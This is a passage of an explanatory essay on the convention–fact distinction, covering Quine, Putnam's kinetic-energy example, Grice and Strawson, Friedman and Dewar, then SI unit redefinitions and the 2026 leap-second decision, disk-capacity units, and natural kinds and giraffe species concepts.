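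Mueller, in *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction*, separates Duhem's thesis from Quine's stronger claim. Duhem's thesis implies only that when a prediction fails, any statement used to make it is a candidate for revision. Quine held that we can keep any statement, whatever happens, if we change enough of the others. Someone who believed there were brick houses on Elm Street, but saw none there, could keep the belief by claiming to have hallucinated. Quine also held that no statement is immune to revision, even in logic, since physicists had considered giving up the law of excluded middle (that either a statement or its denial is true) to simplify quantum mechanics.

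On this view, a definition is at most a statement that we are very reluctant to give up. Quine agreed with Carnap that we choose whether to talk about classes, the collections that mathematicians study, by choosing a convenient framework, but only if Carnap would admit the same about scientific hypotheses. For Quine, the question of whether classes exist differs only in degree from the question of whether brick houses exist. The first seems more like a matter of convenience and the second more like a matter of fact, but the difference depends on which beliefs we would rather adjust.

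The claim that we can keep any statement is the weakest part of this view. Adolf Grünbaum, who also defended Reichenbach's view of simultaneity, argued that this claim does not follow from Duhem's thesis. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis and the old assumptions are not all true, but not that anyone could find new assumptions that, together with the same hypothesis, predict what happened. Trivial new assumptions are always available. For example, after seeing a black swan, a person can keep the sentence "All swans are white" by deciding that "white" includes black, but the sentence then expresses a different belief.

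Grünbaum also offered a counterexample from geometry. Suppose surveyors compare copper, wooden and glass rods throughout a region and find that the rods always agree in length. This is strong evidence that heat and other differential forces are not distorting them. The surveyors define equal lengths by these rods, measure a circle, and find that its circumference is 3.81 times its diameter. A defender of Euclid could still blame heat, but the surveyors have checked for that. The defender could also redefine "equal length", but would then be defending a different hypothesis in the same words. A holist can correctly reply that the check on the rods also rests on assumptions, so the refutation is not absolutely certain, but this is a much weaker claim than Quine's. Quine conceded in a 1962 letter to Grünbaum that the thesis as he had used it was probably trivial.

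Mueller adds that the strong claim undermines Quine's own aim of making all our beliefs answerable to experience. If we may keep any belief at will, we never have to change one in response to experience. In practice, further evidence often helps us choose which belief to change, as it did when astronomers saw Neptune. Quine also later withdrew the claim that evidence bears only on the whole of science at once. His later position is closer to Duhem's, but it is still a problem for conventionalists, because they cannot identify conventions simply by looking for statements that no single experiment would overturn.

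### Kinetic energy before and after relativity

In *Carnap and logical truth*, Quine (1960) restated his view in a way that leaves room for conventions. People do adopt some sentences by stipulation, but this is a fact about the act of adopting them, not a lasting property of the sentences. Once a sentence is in use, scientists treat it like any other. A review of *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy* quotes him as still calling stipulation "unproblematic as a source of truth" in 1986, though he thought it could not explain the whole of logic.

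The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in 1962. Before Einstein, physicists used "kinetic energy", the energy of a moving body, as short for half its mass times the square of its speed, or ½mv². That looks like a pure abbreviation, and nobody would expect an experiment to refute it. But special relativity requires the laws of physics to take the same form for all observers moving at constant velocity, and the old formula did not fit. With c for the speed of light, the new one is

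kinetic energy = mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) = ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The old definition survives as the first term. At everyday speeds the other terms are tiny. A one-tonne car travelling at 30 metres per second has 450,000 joules of kinetic energy by the old formula, and relativity adds about three billionths of a joule. For a space station orbiting at 7.7 kilometres per second, the correction is about five parts in ten billion. Near the speed of light the two formulas give completely different results:

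| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Old formula, in units of mc² | Relativity, in units of mc² | Relativity ÷ old formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 1.008 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.155 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 0.405 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| 99% | 0.490 | 6.09 | 12.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.499 | 21.4 | 42.8 |

An experiment can show the difference. An electron that starts from rest and crosses a million volts gains a known amount of energy from the electric field and reaches about 94% of the speed of light. If that energy were equal to ½mv², the electron would travel at almost twice the speed of light.

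An experiment can bear on a definition by showing that one term has been used for two different quantities. "Kinetic energy" used to mean three things: ½mv², the energy that a force gives to a body by speeding it up, and the quantity whose total stays the same when perfectly elastic balls collide. In Newton's physics, one quantity fits all three descriptions. In relativity, ½mv² no longer fits the other two, and physicists kept the name for the quantity that does. They could have kept it for ½mv² and invented a new name for the other quantity. The choice of name was a convention, but physicists discovered that no single quantity fits all three descriptions.

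Putnam concluded that a term like "energy" gets its meaning from a cluster of laws, so scientists can give up one of them, even the one that began as the definition, and still be talking about energy. He still counted "All bachelors are unmarried" as analytic, because "bachelor" has a single criterion and no important laws depend on it. Shapiro (2018), in *Changing the subject*, summarizes Putnam as holding that Quine was wrong to deny the analytic-synthetic distinction altogether but right that it is of no significant use in the philosophy of science.

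Putnam also explained why the formula had seemed beyond doubt. Tsou (2010) recounts in *Putnam’s Account of Apriority and Scientific Change* that physicists may have adopted ½mv² by stipulation and Newton's law of gravitation by generalizing from observations of the planets and their moons. But later physicists used both in the same way, as background to many experiments that tested something else. A physicist who got a wrong result would not usually suspect either of them. Putnam called such statements framework principles and thought that only a rival theory could overthrow them, because without one, physicists did not know what evidence against them would look like.

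### Sorting new cases

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) argued that Quine's arguments do not remove the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. People who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them, even to statements they have never met before. For example, they would call "Every nephew has an aunt or an uncle" analytic and "Every nephew has been to school" synthetic. They could not do this by memorizing a list, so the words must mark some difference.

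When philosophers agree about which statements are analytic, they might not be tracking the difference they have in mind. Astrologers also agree about a newborn's star sign, which shows that they are tracking birthdays but not that birthdays determine character. Grice and Strawson considered whether philosophers might similarly share a mistaken theory that makes some statements appear special. They replied that Quine needed a separate argument to show that this had happened, and that criticizing definitions of "analytic" did not provide one.

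They thought he had asked too much of a definition anyway. "True", "false", "statement" and "fact" may also be impossible to define strictly without using one another, but few people conclude that these words are meaningless. They also objected that if no two sentences ever mean the same, no translation is ever correct. And if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, two sentences are synonyms when the same answers are true of both. Someone who rejects the idea of synonyms as senseless therefore seems to have to reject meaning as well.

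Grice and Strawson explained the distinction by example instead. Suppose a neighbour says that her three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We would not believe her, but if the child explained the theory and answered our questions, we would have to admit that she was right. Now suppose she says that her three-year-old is an adult, and insists she doesn't mean he is mature or has stopped growing. We would not know what to look for. Whatever the child was like, we would at most discover what she had meant by "adult". We can recognize the difference between not believing her and not understanding her without a definition of "analytic".

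They also used Quine's exception against him. He understood synonymy when someone had created one expression as an abbreviation of another, but professed not to understand it otherwise. They compared him to a man who understands how one thing can fit into another when someone made it to fit, but not in any other case.

Grice and Strawson answered the claim that every statement is open to revision by distinguishing two ways of giving a statement up. We can decide that it was false, or we can change what its words mean. If people began to call any man who lives alone a bachelor, the sentence "All bachelors are unmarried" would become false, but nobody would have discovered anything about bachelors. Grice and Strawson could therefore accept that we might give up any sentence and still hold that some sentences are analytic as long as their words keep their present meanings.

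This works well for bachelors but less well for kinetic energy. Physicists might have learned that ½mv² was the wrong value for kinetic energy, or they might have changed the meaning of "kinetic energy", and the history fits both descriptions. Grice and Strawson allowed that in some scientific cases it might be pointless to insist on an answer, though they said they knew too little science to give an example. Kinetic energy, which is Putnam's example, seems to be such a case. Grice and Strawson were right that there are clear definitions and clear factual claims, but this doesn't help a scientist classify a statement that lies between them.

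### Principles that a theory presupposes

Michael Friedman drew the line by the job a principle does within a theory. According to Tsou, Friedman divides physical theories into mathematics, principles that connect the mathematics to observable things, and empirical laws that physicists can test once the rest is in place:

| Theory | Mathematics | Connecting principle | Empirical law |
|---|---|---|---|
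| Newtonian mechanics | Euclidean geometry | Newton's laws of motion | Law of gravitation |
| Special relativity | Minkowski's four-dimensional space-time | Light has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion | Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism |
| General relativity | Riemann's geometry of curved spaces | Gravity is locally equivalent to acceleration | Einstein's equations for gravity |

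Newton's law of gravitation specifies how strongly bodies attract one another. To get a testable prediction from it, an astronomer needs the laws of motion to turn forces into accelerations, and geometry and calculus to turn accelerations into orbits. An observed orbit can be evidence against the law of gravitation only because the astronomer takes the laws of motion and the mathematics for granted. Friedman calls these assumed principles constitutive. They are fixed for anyone working within the theory, but physicists can replace them when they move to a new theory, as they replaced Euclid's geometry.

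Friedman objected to the holist view that a principle is special only because scientists are reluctant to revise it. He argued that a principle can make tests possible without being firmly established. His examples were calculus, which was new and controversial when Newton's physics relied on it, and Riemann's geometry, which was not well established in physics when Einstein used it. Tsou gives an example of a firmly established claim that can still be tested. Scientists firmly accept Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance), but they can also test it, and the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen independent ways of measuring it.

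But the principles that a theory presupposes need not be conventions. Stump, in *Conceptual Change and the Philosophy of Science*, describes a biologist who opens a new box of Petri dishes, finds something growing in one of them and throws it away as contaminated. She doesn't consider whether life has arisen spontaneously in the dish, because growth in a sterile dish has become a criterion of contamination, almost part of the definition. Yet biologists rely on this criterion because experiments by Louis Pasteur and others settled whether life arises spontaneously under such conditions, and enough repeatable evidence could reopen the question. Stump accepts that even constitutive principles are ultimately empirical. Friedman's distinction is therefore useful for separating what scientists must assume from what they can currently test, but it doesn't identify which assumptions are only choices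 of definition.

### Conventions relative to a starting theory

In *Equivalence and Convention*, Dewar (2023) finds Quine's objections to a general division between convention and fact convincing, but notes that physics contains clear conventions, such as units. Dewar's solution is to ask what happens when somebody adds a statement to a theory they have already chosen, rather than to search a finished theory for its conventional parts.

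A convention should add no content to a theory. For a simple definition, this means that any statement in the old vocabulary that follows from the enlarged theory already followed from the old one. Logicians call the enlarged theory a conservative extension of the old one. But this condition is too strict for some conventions in physics. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball moves at 8 metres per second towards a 3-kilogram ball at rest. Their centre of mass moves at 2 metres per second. A physicist may describe the collision from a viewpoint in which the centre of mass is at rest, and subtracting 2 from each velocity gives 6 and −2. The rule "the centre of mass is at rest" now implies that the lighter ball moves at 6 metres per second, which did not follow before. However, the balls still approach each other at 8 metres per second and will collide in the same way.

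Dewar therefore counts only invariant sentences, those that have the same truth value in all the descriptions we treat as equivalent. The speed of approach is invariant here and the speed of each ball is not. If T₀ is the starting theory, his condition is:

A statement is a convention relative to T₀ if every invariant sentence in the language of T₀ that follows from T₀ and the statement together also follows from T₀ alone.

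Whether a statement is a convention depends on which descriptions we treat as equivalent. Someone who believes in absolute rest, as Newton did, will regard "the centre of mass is at rest" as a hypothesis that may be false. Similarly, Reichenbach's rule for setting distant clocks has a parameter ε, which is 1/2 if light takes the same time in each direction. Setting ε = 1/2 is a convention if descriptions that make the same predictions are equivalent, but it is a claim about light's one-way speed if light has a true one-way speed that nobody can measure.

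Whether a statement counts as a convention also depends on the starting theory. If T₀ describes how bodies move but contains no notion of force, then "force is mass times acceleration" adds nothing about their motion and is a convention. If T₀ already measures force by how far a spring stretches, the same sentence is a claim that experiments could refute. A textbook that presents the sentence with the rest of mechanics is compatible with either starting theory. Dewar calls the identification of conventions a "one-way process" for this reason. We can tell when adding a statement to a theory would add only a convention, but we cannot in general pick out the conventions in a theory that already contains them. He connects this with Quine's later view that stipulation is visible only at what Putnam called "the moving frontier of science".

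The obvious objection is that we now need to know which descriptions are equivalent, and it isn't clear that evidence could settle this. Dewar accepts the point and treats the standard of equivalence as a further convention, to be judged by its usefulness. He recommends treating theories as equivalent when they make the same predictions and each translates into the other, because physicists can then use whichever is easier without arguing about which is true. He would call a person who insists on a stricter standard unwise but not mistaken. This will not persuade a philosopher who thinks there is a fact about absolute rest. It will not persuade a strict holist either, because the condition takes for granted what follows logically from what. But Dewar's approach improves on the circle of definitions, because anyone who accepts a starting theory, its logic and a standard of equivalence can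 work out the answer.

### What remains of the distinction

Quine's arguments make it hard to believe in a permanent division between conventions and facts, but we can still separate the two for a particular purpose. In the first section, it was hard to explain why a different list of continents only changes a definition, whereas a different theory of dark energy is a new hypothesis. Dewar's condition gives an explanation. If we add "Europe and Asia are separate continents" to a complete map of the world's land, the addition implies nothing new about where the land is. But if we add "the density of dark energy never changes", together with the rest of the standard model, to a record of what astronomers have observed so far, we get new predictions about the distances of galaxies they have not yet measured, and these may turn out to be wrong.

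The distinction can also shift over time. Mueller reads Putnam as replacing the old division with one that depends on context, so that people can rely on a statement without question in one inquiry and need evidence for it in another, even if its words keep their meanings. The formula ½mv² for kinetic energy was a sensible definition for a physicist in 1850 and is a very good approximation for an engineer today, but it is false for an electron in a particle accelerator.

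Quine's claim about degrees is also partly right, and Putnam's clusters suggest that the degree depends on how many scientific laws a term connects. A school system can change its definition of "continent" without disturbing much else, because few laws use the word. Many laws use "energy", so changing its definition affects what physicists say about collisions, heat and electricity. The more laws a term connects, the more likely a proposal to redefine it is also a claim about the world, as physicists found when they redefined the kilogram and the kelvin.

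## How unit definitions and measurements change places

The International System of Units (SI), the modern metric system, is a good test of both views because its definitions are written down and each took effect on a known date. On 20 May 2019, a metal cylinder near Paris stopped having a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, although nothing had happened to the cylinder itself. Quality Digest (2018) reported that delegates representing 60 countries had voted in November 2018 to base every unit on natural phenomena instead of physical objects. As a result, some values that had been fixed by definition became measured values, and vice versa.

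### What fixing a constant does

Physicists used to measure the speed of light using a metre and a second whose definitions did not depend on it. In 1983 they instead fixed the speed at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and kept the existing definition of the second, which is based on the frequency of a particular radiation from caesium atoms. The fixed speed now determines the length of the metre, which is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

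The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the assembly of governments that decides on the SI, later extended this method to all seven base units by defining them from constants with fixed numerical values (CGPM, 2018). For the kilogram it used the Planck constant, h, which links the frequency of light to its energy. The unit of h combines the kilogram, the metre and the second. Because the metre and second are already defined, only one size of kilogram makes h exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ in that unit.

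An instrument called a Kibble balance connects h to an object on a scale. The experimenter first passes a current I through a coil in a magnetic field, and adjusts it until the magnetic force supports a mass m against gravity, g. She then moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage U that this creates. The strength of the field and the length of the wire affect both steps equally and cancel, which leaves

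m × g × v = U × I

Two quantum effects let her express the right-hand side as K × h, where K contains only whole numbers and frequencies she can count. Before 2019, she put a known mass on the balance and calculated h = mgv/K. Now she takes h as given and uses the same apparatus and readings to calculate m = Kh/(gv).

### Three statements before and after 2019

The cylinder near Paris is the international prototype of the kilogram, made of platinum and iridium. From 1889 to 2019 its mass was one kilogram by definition, whatever happened to it. When the definition changed, its mass was still one kilogram, but now with an uncertainty of 10 micrograms. In 2023 measurement scientists estimated its mass at 7 micrograms less than a kilogram, give or take 20. The uncertainty had grown because laboratories that weigh objects with the new definition disagree by more than their estimated errors.

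From 1954, the definition of the kelvin set the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together, at exactly 273.16 kelvins. The Boltzmann constant, k, which relates temperature to the energy of moving molecules, was then a measured quantity. In 2019 a new definition fixed the value of k instead, and the triple point became a measured quantity.

One of the best experiments on k shows how. The speed of sound in argon at very low pressure depends on the temperature T and the mass m of an argon atom:

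speed² = 5kT/(3m)

At the triple point of water, the speed is about 307.8 metres per second, which makes the product kT about 3.771 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists used to divide this product by exactly 273.16 kelvins to find k. They now divide it by the fixed value of k to find the temperature. The measurement of kT was uncertain by 3.7 parts in ten million. This uncertainty moved from k to the temperature of the triple point, where it amounts to 0.0001 kelvins.

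| Statement | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype has a mass of 1 kg | Exact | Measured: 7 micrograms less, ± 20 (2023) |
| The triple point of water is 273.16 K | Exact | Measured, ± 0.0001 K |
| k is 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin | Measured, ± 3.7 parts in ten million | Exact |
| Light travels at 299,792,458 m/s (changed in 1983) | Measured, ± about 1 m/s | Exact |

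Students still "measure" the speed of light, but the experiment now tests their tape and timer rather than the textbook value. Suppose a class sends a laser pulse to a mirror and back. Their tape gives a path of 30.00 metres and their timer gives 100.4 nanoseconds, so they calculate 298.8 million metres per second. Air accounts for about a tenth of the shortfall, because it slows light slightly. The rest means that the path was about 9 centimetres longer than the tape showed, or that the timer was off by about 0.3 nanoseconds.

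Physicists can still discover new facts about light. They can check whether pulses of different colours travel equally fast in a vacuum, or whether round trips take the same time in different directions. If they found a difference, "the speed of light" would not name a single speed, and the definition of the metre would need revising.

These exchanges support Quine's view that a stipulation need not last. The triple point of water was 273.16 kelvins by definition for 65 years, and a better experiment could now correct that value. Yet at any given time the official text specifies which statements are definitions, so the distinction Quine doubted, between definitions and empirical claims, is clear in this case. He could fairly reply that most of science has no official text.

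### How evidence limits the choice

A committee could define the kilogram as the mass of a particular bar of soap. The soap would then have a mass of one kilogram forever, and each time somebody washed their hands with it, the mass of everything else, in kilograms, would increase. No observation could prove this definition false, but it would make physics unworkable, because mass would no longer be conserved and the mass of the Moon would depend on how much soap people had used.

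When metrologists compared the prototype kilogram with its official copies around 1990, most of the copies had gained about 50 micrograms relative to it over a century. Because the kilogram was defined as the prototype's mass, the copies had changed by definition and the prototype had not. Physically, either could have lost or gained material, and nobody could tell which from the comparison alone. A good standard must be stable, and metrologists can judge its stability only by comparing it with other things they have reason to think are stable.

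The Earth was a poor standard for the same reason. The second was originally defined as 1/86,400 of an average day. By the 1930s astronomers had found that the Moon, Mercury and the Sun seemed to be running ahead of their predicted positions, each in proportion to its usual speed across the sky. They concluded that the Earth's rotation was slowing down, which was much simpler than keeping the day as their standard and looking for forces that sped up all these bodies in the same proportion. Keeping the day would have been one of Reichenbach's permissible but very inconvenient coordinative definitions.

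A standard must also be reproducible, so that laboratories can get the same unit without exchanging equipment. Before fixing h, metrologists asked for at least three independent experiments that agreed, each with an uncertainty below 5 parts in 100 million and one below 2 parts. The experiments had to include both Kibble balances and a method that counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. The two methods disagreed around 2010, which delayed the redefinition. If the Conference had fixed a poor value of h, the new kilogram would have differed noticeably from the old one, and existing shop scales and drug doses would technically have been wrong.

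### Checking the first thermometers

All these checks use instruments that somebody had already calibrated. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang asked how anyone could have checked the first thermometers. A maker of mercury thermometers assumes that mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. To test this, she would have to compare the mercury's volume with the temperature, which requires a thermometer she already trusts. Marking the scale raises the same problem, since she also needs a trusted thermometer to find out whether water always boils at the same temperature.

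The choice of liquid affected the temperature reading. Thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water can all be marked to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. A strict conventionalist might tell thermometer makers to pick one liquid and define its expansion as uniform.

In Chang's history, people first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold. They then built thermoscopes, instruments that showed whether something was getting warmer but had no numerical scale. At first, people trusted thermoscopes only because they mostly agreed with sensation. But thermoscopes were more consistent. Lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one, while a thermoscope gives one reading, so people came to prefer the instrument when the two conflicted. They then used thermoscopes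 to find that boiling water was a fairly steady reference as long as they controlled the air pressure and the vessel, which allowed them to add a numerical scale. At each stage they corrected the standard they had started from, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming any theory of heat. He required only that instruments of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass agreed at 0 and 100 °C but differed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the kinds of glass expanded differently. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he chose air.

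Regnault's test could rule out a bad standard but could not prove that a standard that passed was right, since instruments can agree and share an error. The case for using air grew stronger when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and experiments showed that air thermometers followed his scale closely. Experiments therefore gave people good reason to drop the convention that mercury expands uniformly, even though no experiment could compare mercury directly with the true temperature.

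### Redefining the second

Metrologists now face a similar choice about time. A second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of the caesium radiation, and the best caesium clocks realize it to about one part in 10¹⁶, an error of one second in 300 million years. Optical clocks use visible or near-visible light, which has a much higher frequency, and some are a hundred times more accurate. Physicists can compare two optical clocks to a few parts in 10¹⁸, but they cannot express either clock's frequency in cycles per second that precisely, because caesium clocks do not realize the second accurately enough.

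The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, describes the candidate definitions in BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second*:

| Option | What it would fix | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The frequency of one optical transition | Simple, and similar to the present definition | Several transitions compete, and a better clock could require another redefinition |
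| 2a | A weighted average of several transitions | Nobody has to pick one winner | Harder to understand, and hard for one laboratory to realize alone |
| 2b | The same average, with weights that people can update | Keeps up with better clocks | No agreed process for updating the weights |
| 3 | Another constant, such as the electron's mass | Does not depend on a choice of atom | No such constant is known accurately enough |

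A transition is a change between two energy states of an atom, in which the atom absorbs or gives off light of a particular frequency. The average in option 2 is geometric, ν₁^w₁ × ν₂^w₂ × …, where the ν are the frequencies and the weights w add up to 1. Averaging reduces the effect of an error in any one frequency. If an unnoticed effect shifts one transition by 4 parts in 10¹⁸ and that transition has a weight of a quarter, the length of the second changes by only 1 part in 10¹⁸, compared with 4 parts under option 1.

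BIPM compares an error of this kind to dropping the old prototype kilogram, after which "the weight of the Universe would change". It considers the risk small and cites a precedent from 1997, when metrologists began correcting caesium clocks for the heat radiation around them, which slightly alters the atoms' frequency. The correction changed the ratios between caesium and other clocks but had no practical effect on routine timekeeping. Option 2b would mix convention with evidence the most, because new measurements would regularly change the weights in the definition.

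Whichever optical option the Conference chooses, the frequency of caesium, which is exact today, will have to be measured, as the temperature of the triple point of water now is. BIPM expects the frequency to have an uncertainty of about one part in 10¹⁶, or a millionth of a cycle per second.

Redefining the second still requires both a choice of definition and better evidence. The Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency (CCTF, 2025) found no consensus on whether to use one transition or several, or on which ones. It also noted inconsistencies between optical clocks and said that nobody had yet shown two clocks of the same type from different laboratories to agree within 5 parts in 10¹⁸. There has been some progress since. LNE-OP's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) reports that a strontium clock in Paris helped to calibrate international atomic time for a year, with an uncertainty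 of about 2 parts in 10¹⁶.

Calosso (2025) contrasts the present competition with 1967, when caesium was the clear choice, but the history may be less simple. In the abstract for a talk on how caesium won, Mileti (2026) argues that technical comparisons were vital, but that the final decision also depended on negotiations between institutions and on wider strategic concerns. One would expect this if evidence can rule out bad standards but leave several good ones.

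The General Conference met in Versailles in October 2026 and did not redefine the second. BIPM's timetable included a draft resolution to continue work on the redefinition, with a decision due in 2030 if there is consensus and the clocks meet the criteria. According to AiSeek's *General Conference on Weights and Measures votes to abolish leap seconds* (2026), an automated news summary, the delegates agreed to continue on that basis.

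The General Conference on Weights and Measures has changed how the world counts seconds. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil clocks, uses atomic seconds, but since 1972 timekeepers have occasionally added a leap second to keep it within 0.9 seconds of time measured by the Earth's rotation. 罗 (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, counts 27 additions and no removals so far. According to *第28回国際度量衡総会（CGPM）でうるう秒の実質的な廃⽌が決定* (2026), an announcement by the Japanese national research institute NICT, the Conference will allow a gap of up to 3,600 seconds from 20 May 2027, so clocks should need no such adjustment for at least several centuries.

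The decision changes neither the length of the second nor the Earth's rotation, but the official time of a future sunrise will differ slightly from what it would have been under the old rule. Evidence contributed to this decision too. The Earth has recently been turning faster, and Spiegel (2026), in *国際度量衡総会，閏秒やめるってよ*, gives a 30% chance that timekeepers would have had to remove a second by 2035. No computer network has ever had to do that, and the resolution compares the cost of preparing for it to that of the millennium bug. Spiegel adds that nobody has decided what to do when the gap reaches an hour.

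### Units that people leave out

Metrologists write their conventions down, but in everyday life people often leave them unstated. An American gallon holds 3.785 litres and an imperial gallon 4.546, so a car that travels 30 miles on a gallon in Ohio travels 36 in Scotland. A cup of flour is about 237 millilitres in an American recipe and 250 in an Australian one.

Computer storage causes the same confusion. Someone who buys a 500 GB disk and plugs it into a Windows computer will see a capacity of about 466 GB. The manufacturer uses "giga" as the SI does, to mean a billion, so the disk holds 500,000,000,000 bytes. Windows uses the same abbreviation for 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, which is 1,073,741,824:

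500,000,000,000 ÷ 1,073,741,824 ≈ 465.7

The larger unit has its own name, the gibibyte (GiB), but Windows does not use that name. A Mac counts in billions and shows the same disk as 500 GB. The gap grows with each larger prefix, from 2.3% for kilobytes to 6.9% for gigabytes and 9.1% for terabytes, so it has become more noticeable as disks have grown.

No bytes are missing, so the buyer has no reason to return the disk. But suppose Windows shows only 440 GB. The difference in units explains the drop from 500 to 466, but not the further drop to 440, which is about 28 billion bytes. The manufacturer may have reserved that space for a hidden recovery partition, or the disk may be smaller than labeled. The buyer can find out by inspecting the disk.

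## The view that classifications can be right or wrong, tested on species

Many philosophers think that some classifications are truer than others, although nobody thinks that a gibibyte is a truer unit than a gigabyte. These philosophers believe in natural kinds, groupings that reflect real structure in the world and not only human interests, and they call a classification right when it matches these kinds. Their main argument is that a good category supports predictions about cases nobody has examined. A chemist who finds that one sample of pure copper melts at 1,085 °C can expect the next sample to do the same, but finding the melting point of one object in a kitchen drawer gives no basis for predicting the melting points of the others.

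In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill similarly contrasted white things, which have little in common except their colour, with horses, which share more properties than anyone could list. He called groups like horses "real Kinds". A community can define "horse" as it likes, but it cannot decide by agreement how much we can learn about one horse from studying another.

Every copper atom has 29 protons, which explains why samples of copper behave alike. Species have no such essence, since a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and evolution can eventually change any feature that tigers now share. Realists about species therefore need another account of what makes tigers a kind.

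### Boyd's clusters of properties

The American philosopher Richard Boyd gave the best-known account. On his view, a kind can be a homeostatic property cluster. This is a group of properties that could occur separately but often occur together, either because some make the others more likely or because the same underlying processes produce them all. Tigers, for example, resemble one another because they inherit genes from common ancestors, spread them by interbreeding and face similar pressures from their surroundings. A tiger can lack some of the usual properties, and it may sometimes be unclear whether an animal belongs to the kind.

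A kind differs from a coincidence because causes keep its properties together. Suppose all the left-handed teachers in a village happen to drive red cars. The two properties cluster, but nothing keeps them together, so we have no reason to expect the next left-handed teacher to buy a red car. Hacking (1991) suggests in *On Boyd* that Boyd's account explains how Mill's real Kinds could have an almost inexhaustible number of properties that do not follow from one another.

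Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, write that Boyd's theory is becoming the received view, but they object that it neglects many kinds. For example, microbiologists often put two strains of bacteria in one species if about 95% of their shared DNA matches, without claiming to know what keeps the DNA similar. The 95% cutoff is also partly a choice.

Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that the popular version of the theory may differ from Boyd's own. For Boyd, a category is natural when it helps a particular science predict and explain what it studies. Different sciences might need different categories, so his realism is more modest than it first appears.

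Many biologists would object that a species is not a kind. According to *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, most biologists and philosophers prefer to regard a species as an individual, a single thing with a beginning, a history and an end. On this view, a tiger is part of its species roughly as a person is part of a family, and it doesn't need to resemble the other parts. But we can still ask whether two populations are parts of one individual or of two.

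### Many groupings can be real

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends what he calls promiscuous realism. He agrees that kinds are real but denies that there is only one correct way to sort things into them. Botanists who trace ancestry place an oak closer to a rose than to a pine, whereas foresters group it with the pine because both are trees. We can predict from the oak's ancestry that it flowers, and from its being a tree that it will shade the plants beneath it. Neither grouping is a more detailed version of the other, because each puts together plants that the other separates.

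Dupré thinks that the classification we should use depends on our purpose, but that people do not create the kinds by agreement, since oaks and pines would cast shade whatever foresters called them. Critics worry that this view makes almost any grouping real. But a realist can reject a grouping such as plants whose English names begin with O, because it supports no predictions except about spelling. If Dupré is right, an answer can depend on a convention and still describe real structure, because the convention only selects one real grouping from several.

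Marc Ereshefsky doubts that the word "species" picks out a single sort of group. Tigers may be a real group even if the groups that biologists call species have nothing important in common. Interbreeding holds some of these groups together, but many organisms reproduce without sex, and ancestry or a shared way of life unites them instead. Ereshefsky proposed in 1992 that biologists should eventually replace "species" with a separate term for each sort of group. On this view, "species" is like "jade", which jewellers use for two minerals with different chemistry, and a count of all the world's species adds up different sorts of thing.

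Biologists have kept the word "species", but whenever they use it they need to settle whether a group of organisms is distinct and whether it is distinct in the way that makes it a species. Evidence can help much more with the first question than with the second.

### One pair of giraffes under three definitions

A species concept is a rule for deciding which organisms count as one species, and biologists have proposed more than twenty. Three are especially important here:

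- **Biological:** a species is a group of natural populations that can interbreed with one another but are reproductively isolated from other such groups. The biologist Ernst Mayr made this definition popular.
- **Phylogenetic:** a species is the smallest group of organisms that share an ancestry and that biologists can tell apart from all others by some consistent feature.
- **Lineage-based:** a species is a set of connected populations, or metapopulation, that evolves separately from others over many generations.

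The Masai giraffe lives in southern Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia, and the reticulated giraffe lives mainly in northern Kenya. Fennessy et al. (2016) found that each has variants at two places in its DNA that other giraffes lack. At one of these places, the Masai giraffe has an extra stretch of 33 DNA letters.

Giraffes of different kinds interbreed in zoos. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *Giraffe Taxonomy* states that there is no evidence of interbreeding in the wild. This seems too strong, because a 2023 genome study led by Coimbra and co-authored by Julian Fennessy, the foundation's co-founder, reported limited hybridization among three giraffe species in Kenya.

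| Concept | What biologists would ask | Masai and reticulated giraffes |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, strict reading | Are they unable to interbreed? | One species, given the hybrids in zoos |
| Biological, looser reading | Do they rarely interbreed in the wild? | Two species |
| Phylogenetic | Can a consistent feature tell them apart? | Two species, because of the DNA differences |
| Lineage-based | Have they been evolving separately? | Probably two species, since hybridization is limited |

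The giraffes and their DNA are the same in every row, so the answer depends on a convention, but it also depends on evidence. If new surveys found that giraffes across a wide area of central Kenya were of mixed parentage, and that the mixing was increasing, the looser biological and lineage-based verdicts would change to one species. The phylogenetic verdict might eventually change too, because interbreeding would spread the extra DNA into both populations.

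The biological concept is hardest to apply to populations that never meet, such as birds on two distant islands. Biologists can only guess whether these birds would interbreed if they had the chance. Biologists can apply the phylogenetic concept to such populations, which *New perspectives on the nature of species* presents as an advantage. However, this concept can divide organisms very finely. In Fennessy's 2016 study, DNA from mitochondria, which animals inherit from their mothers, placed giraffes on seven distinct branches. A biologist who treated every such branch as a species would count seven species of giraffe.

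### De Queiroz's proposal

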